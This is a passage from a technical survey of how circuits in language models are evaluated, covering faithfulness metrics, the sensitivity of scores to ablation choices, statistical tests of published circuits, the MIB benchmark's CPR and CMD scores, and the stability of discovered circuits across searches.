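where $m(\varnothing)$ is the readout with every component ablated. Suppose the gap is 4.0 in the intact model, 3.4 with the circuit alone and 1.0 with everything ablated. Faithfulness is then 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. Dividing 3.4 by 4.0 would give 0.85, but by that measure a circuit with no components at all would score 0.25. Mueller and colleagues subtract the baseline in their benchmark so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means the same gap as in the intact model. The score can exceed 1 if the ablated components normally work against the correct answer.

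High faithfulness is not enough, because the whole model always scores 1, and one of two redundant routes can do so too. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria when they judged their circuit for indirect object identification. A circuit is complete if removing any subset $K$ of its components affects the circuit and the model alike:

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

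It is minimal if every component $v$ makes a clear difference, at least once some other components are gone:

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

An OR gate with routes A and B shows why both definitions involve subsets. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. However, removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with no route, but the model still answers through B, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B makes it complete. Removing A from this larger circuit does no damage while B is present, but it does once B has been removed, so A still counts as necessary. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check only a small sample.

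### How the score depends on the test

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside their circuit with averages over similar sentences that mention three unrelated names. They reported that the circuit alone recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit gap between the two names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the test on the same circuit.

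| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole heads outside the circuit | Ablate individual connections | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with their mean | Resample them from another prompt | Lower |
| Treat token positions separately | Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Average over about seven prompts per sentence template | Average over more prompts | Higher |
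| Divide the circuit's average gap by the model's | Average the ratios of individual prompts | Much higher |

The score was also higher when the correct name came second in the sentence. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, so the closest test of their claim ablates connections and treats positions separately. In that test, the median score was well over 100%.

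The last row of the table changes only how the score is calculated, not the model. Suppose the intact model has gaps of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 1. Dividing the average gaps gives 98%, while averaging the two ratios, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Some prompts in the real data had ratios of tens of thousands of percent, probably because the intact model's gap was close to zero. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely across prompts. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others, which is why Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

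The choice of replacement mattered most for a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With mean ablation, the fully ablated model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. For resample ablation, Miller and colleagues used prompts about athletes from a different sport, so the inserted outputs favoured a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to zero for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. This shows that a score of zero can come from false information in the replacement, which Li and Janson call spoofing. It doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where recall takes place, not every component it needs.

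A third circuit, which completes variable names in Python function documentation, also did better with mean ablation than with resample ablation when Miller and colleagues ablated connections. It scored low when they kept its components only at the positions its discoverers had named, so the model apparently does part of the computation at other positions.

The direction of patching also matters. If researchers insert the circuit's clean outputs into a run on a corrupted prompt, those outputs can also affect the prediction through connections outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every connection outside the circuit confines the clean signal to the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, so a circuit with a published score of 90% is not necessarily more faithful than one with a score of 80%.

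### Testing published circuits against three ideals

Researchers also can't tell from a percentage whether a circuit is good enough. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the percentage with three statistical tests that a perfect circuit should pass.

1. Equivalence tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On a random prompt, the circuit and the intact model should be equally likely to do better than the other. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
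2. Independence tests whether the behaviour is localized in the circuit. After they remove the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's score on it.
3. Minimality tests for unnecessary connections. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new connections and record the change in score. Every real connection should matter more than nearly all of these random ones.

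They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the circuit is known in advance. One of the other four completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
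| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. The induction and documentation circuits did better, but they come from much smaller models.

These tests are demanding but have limitations. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest passes. A circuit can also fail the independence test for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, if the intact and damaged models both favour common names, their scores will be related even if the damaged model can no longer identify the indirect object. Passing either test means only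 that the data contained no significant evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a poor circuit would pass.

The minimality failures mean that Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Some of these connections may still be needed for completeness, because the test removes connections from the circuit one at a time and so tends to classify backups as unnecessary.

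They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. However, even a large random circuit fails if it lacks one essential connection. If a task needs 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, the chance that it includes them all is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Beating large random circuits is therefore good evidence that the chosen connections matter together, but weak evidence that the circuit is close to the best one.

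For the same two circuits, removing the circuit with resample ablation changed the model's scores more than removing the whole model did, possibly because the remaining components lower the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one. If the intact gap is 3, removing everything might reduce it to 0, while removing only the circuit might leave heads that push it down to −1. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

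### Ranking methods instead of circuits

One localization method may look better than another just because its circuit contains more edges (connections between model components). Mueller and colleagues avoid this in *MIB* by building circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plotting faithfulness against size. They use the same pairs of original and counterfactual prompts for every method and keep a private test set for submissions to a public leaderboard.

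Two scores summarize the curve. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and the best possible value is 0. Two invented methods, measured at four sizes joined by straight lines, show how the scores can disagree:

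| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.32 |

For method A, the three segments contribute 0.04, 0.36 and 0.50 to CPR, and 0.06, 0.04 and 0 to CMD. Method B scores better on CPR because its medium-sized circuits leave out components that oppose the correct answer, while method A scores better on CMD because its circuits behave more like the model.

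Both scores depend mostly on large circuits, because circuits with up to 10% of the edges, the sizes researchers are most likely to study, cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% onwards would get a CMD of about 0.03.

The benchmark covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice questions in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows some of the CMD scores. Higher is better in the last column, which comes from a model with a known circuit, discussed below.

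| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| The same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
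| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs had the best average CPR and CMD across the benchmark. Exact patching, which the attribution methods approximate, did much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. It also measures each edge's effect separately, and these separate effects can poorly predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

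Two features of the benchmark favour some methods over others. It counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so a method that returns a list of heads quickly uses up the allowed number of edges, even if every head is right. It also tests circuits with counterfactual replacements, and methods that searched with the same replacements beat versions that used mean or optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this result because the search then resembles the test. The result doesn't show that counterfactual replacement is the better choice for every claim about a circuit.

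### When the circuit outperforms the model

A more basic problem with CPR as a measure of localization is that it penalizes methods for correctly including some heads. GPT-2 has heads that suppress copying, and a correct account of how it handles names or repeated words should include them. But adding such a head to a circuit lowers the correct answer's logit and therefore CPR.

This effect is large in the published scores for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The learned mask has a CPR of 0.97, close to the 1 that a circuit would get if it matched the model perfectly at every size. Integrated gradients over inputs ranks far higher, with a CPR of 1.85, although the two methods have the same CMD. Mueller and colleagues expected the learned mask to do worse on CPR because it is trained to preserve the model's behaviour.

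The scores of 1.85 and 0.03 cannot come from the same set of circuits. For any single curve,

$$|\text{CPR} - 1| \le \text{CMD}$$

because positive and negative deviations from 1 can cancel in CPR but not in CMD. The explanation is that researchers rank the edges differently for the two scores. For CPR they keep the sign of each edge's estimated effect, so that harmful edges come last. For CMD they use its absolute size. A method that leads on both scores has therefore produced one good set of edge scores, from which researchers build two different families of circuits.

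According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR may be more useful for finding the components that make a model perform well, while CMD may be more useful for explaining the whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. For example, a researcher could reasonably prefer CPR for finding only the heads that support copying, but would need CMD to claim to have found how the model copies.

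*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes an ensemble that combines three versions of edge attribution patching with a learned mask and had the best CPR and CMD on the leaderboard. GIM, a gradient method by Edin and colleagues, later reached an average CPR of 2.13 on the public test set, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients over inputs. Edin and colleagues list the ensemble's scores in three settings. GIM scored 2.24, 2.02 and 2.47 in these, against the ensemble's 2.23, 1.88 and 1.22, so it was clearly ahead only in the third.

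An average CPR of 2.13 means that GIM's circuits typically favour the correct answer about twice as strongly as the intact model does, relative to the ablated baseline. On CMD, GIM roughly matched integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones. That is an improvement, but it does not make the circuits more faithful. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports a method that roughly equals the attribution methods on both scores across four model families, so by early 2026 several approaches had reached a similar level of faithfulness.

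### Models with a known circuit

Faithfulness measures how a circuit behaves, so it can't establish whether a method has found the right edges. To test that, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know. Mueller and colleagues trained one to perform indirect object identification through a circuit they had specified. They measured how well each method separated the circuit's edges from the others by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

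The last column of the benchmark table shows that this ranking differs from the ranking by faithfulness. Integrated gradients over inputs, the overall leader, scored 0.71. Information flow routes scored the same, although their circuits in ordinary models were sometimes no more faithful than random ones. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the random baseline of 0.44. One model and one task are too few to establish which methods find the right edges, and the random baseline was 0.06 away from its expected value. Still, the difference between the rankings is a reason not to treat faithfulness as proof of correct localization. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight combinations of model and task with known circuits, and uses them to train a network that predicts the circuit of a model it has not seen. In preliminary results, the network was competitive with methods that run a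 new search for each model.

Even when a model's circuit is known, which connections belong to it depends on the ablation used. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled Tracr model that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only information about position. Zero ablation deletes this information and breaks the model, so by this test the connection belongs to the circuit. Resampling from another prompt supplies the same positional information, so the output doesn't change and the connection appears not to belong. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampling but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires, and none of the three methods they tested recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, and adapted two of the methods to score edges, all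 three recovered the circuit perfectly.

For ordinary trained models, researchers often use circuits traced by hand as a substitute. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split each component's output into the part from a chosen source and the remainder, then follow both through the model. Their method takes seconds where ACDC often takes hours, and its average area under the ROC curve was 0.97 for the heads in three hand-traced circuits. The same three circuits failed most of the tests by Shi and colleagues, so the score partly measures agreement with the circuits' errors. Those errors may matter less here because Hsu and colleagues compared heads, while the surplus that Shi and colleagues found was in the connections.

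### Circuits at particular positions

Most automatic methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt. But in the copying example from the first section, the previous-token head matters at position 6, where B first occurs, and the induction head matters at position 20, where A returns. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) describes two errors that adding an edge's scores across positions can cause. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the method discards the edge. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

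Both errors affected which edges ranked highest for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Adding scores across positions instead of taking the largest changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a new sample of prompts.

Their own method scores every edge separately at each position, including attention connections between positions. On the later-year task, its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how they count edges. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at all positions, so an edge that matters at only one position in a 15-token prompt counts 15 times.

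Prompts of different lengths make this harder, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues had a language model divide the prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and treated each span as one position. When they also gave the language model the tokens that most influenced the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. The approach requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, which limits it to fairly uniform tasks.

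### Different edges, same function

A method can also return different circuits for the same computation. The copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found with ACDC, for example, differed in their edges but hardly in their function. They call this mismatch phantom specialization, because the circuits only appeared to be specialized for rarer or more common words.

Much of the variation appeared even when word frequency stayed the same. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same frequency band, compared with 68–73% in Pythia-70M. Yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on the prompts of another, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Edges that seemed specific to one frequency band also raised accuracy on the other bands, by 81–97% of their gain on their own band.

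Pythia-1.4B was the one notable exception. Its circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but those found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits kept more edges. In a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it.

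A negative result like this is convincing only if the same procedure can detect real specialization. The check used small transformers trained on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Overlap between circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, averaged 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use clearly different parts of a model, although it might miss a subtler difference.

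The study also shows that a poor circuit can score well on a lenient test. Many researchers keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the selected edges, using the edges common to all frequency conditions. The lenient version raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. Keeping all connections is the right test for a claim that only lists heads, but a high score on it is not evidence for any particular connection between them.

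### Criteria for a localization method

The first criterion is accuracy at equal circuit size. Two methods are comparable only if researchers count the same units (heads, edges, or edges at particular positions) and compare sizes that someone would use. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with integrated gradients on copying. The table gives each circuit's accuracy on the kind of prompts used to find it.

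| Model | ACDC | Integrated gradients, same size | Integrated gradients, larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.49 with 2 times the edges |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.58 with 3 times the edges |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.58 with 3 times the edges |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.60 with 5 times the edges |

Integrated gradients lead the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues but fail badly here. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that taking the highest-scoring edges can produce disconnected pieces that carry no signal to the output. ACDC avoids this because it measures the effect of each removal on the remaining circuit. The tasks, models and readouts also differ from those in the benchmark, so the result doesn't overturn the general ranking. But a method that scores well on average over all circuit sizes may still find a poor small circuit for copying.

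The second criterion is stability across prompts and random seeds. Researchers should repeat the search with new samples and report how much the edge lists overlap and how well each circuit works on the other samples. If the circuits work consistently but their edges differ, the method has found a way to perform the task, but the individual edges are poor candidates for further study. Keeping the edges that recur in most searches helps, but keeping only those that recur in all of them can remove too many. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five frequency conditions retained only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy.

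The third criterion is that the two directions of the test agree. A good circuit should work alone, and the model should fail without it.

| Circuit alone | Model without the circuit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | fails | The circuit contains what the task needs, perhaps with surplus parts |
| works | works | Another route can do the same job |
| fails | fails | The circuit is missing parts, or removing it causes general damage |
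| fails | works | The method has missed the main components |

More than one circuit can pass both tests, working alone and causing the model to fail when removed. All the copying circuits from models with at least 160 million parameters kept at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy when run alone, and removing any of them left at most one correct answer in 225, even though many shared fewer than half of their edges. The two tests also need to use the same readout and the same kind of replacement. Otherwise, a circuit might work alone only because mean ablation preserves the general form of the answer, while the model fails without it only because resampling inserts a wrong answer.
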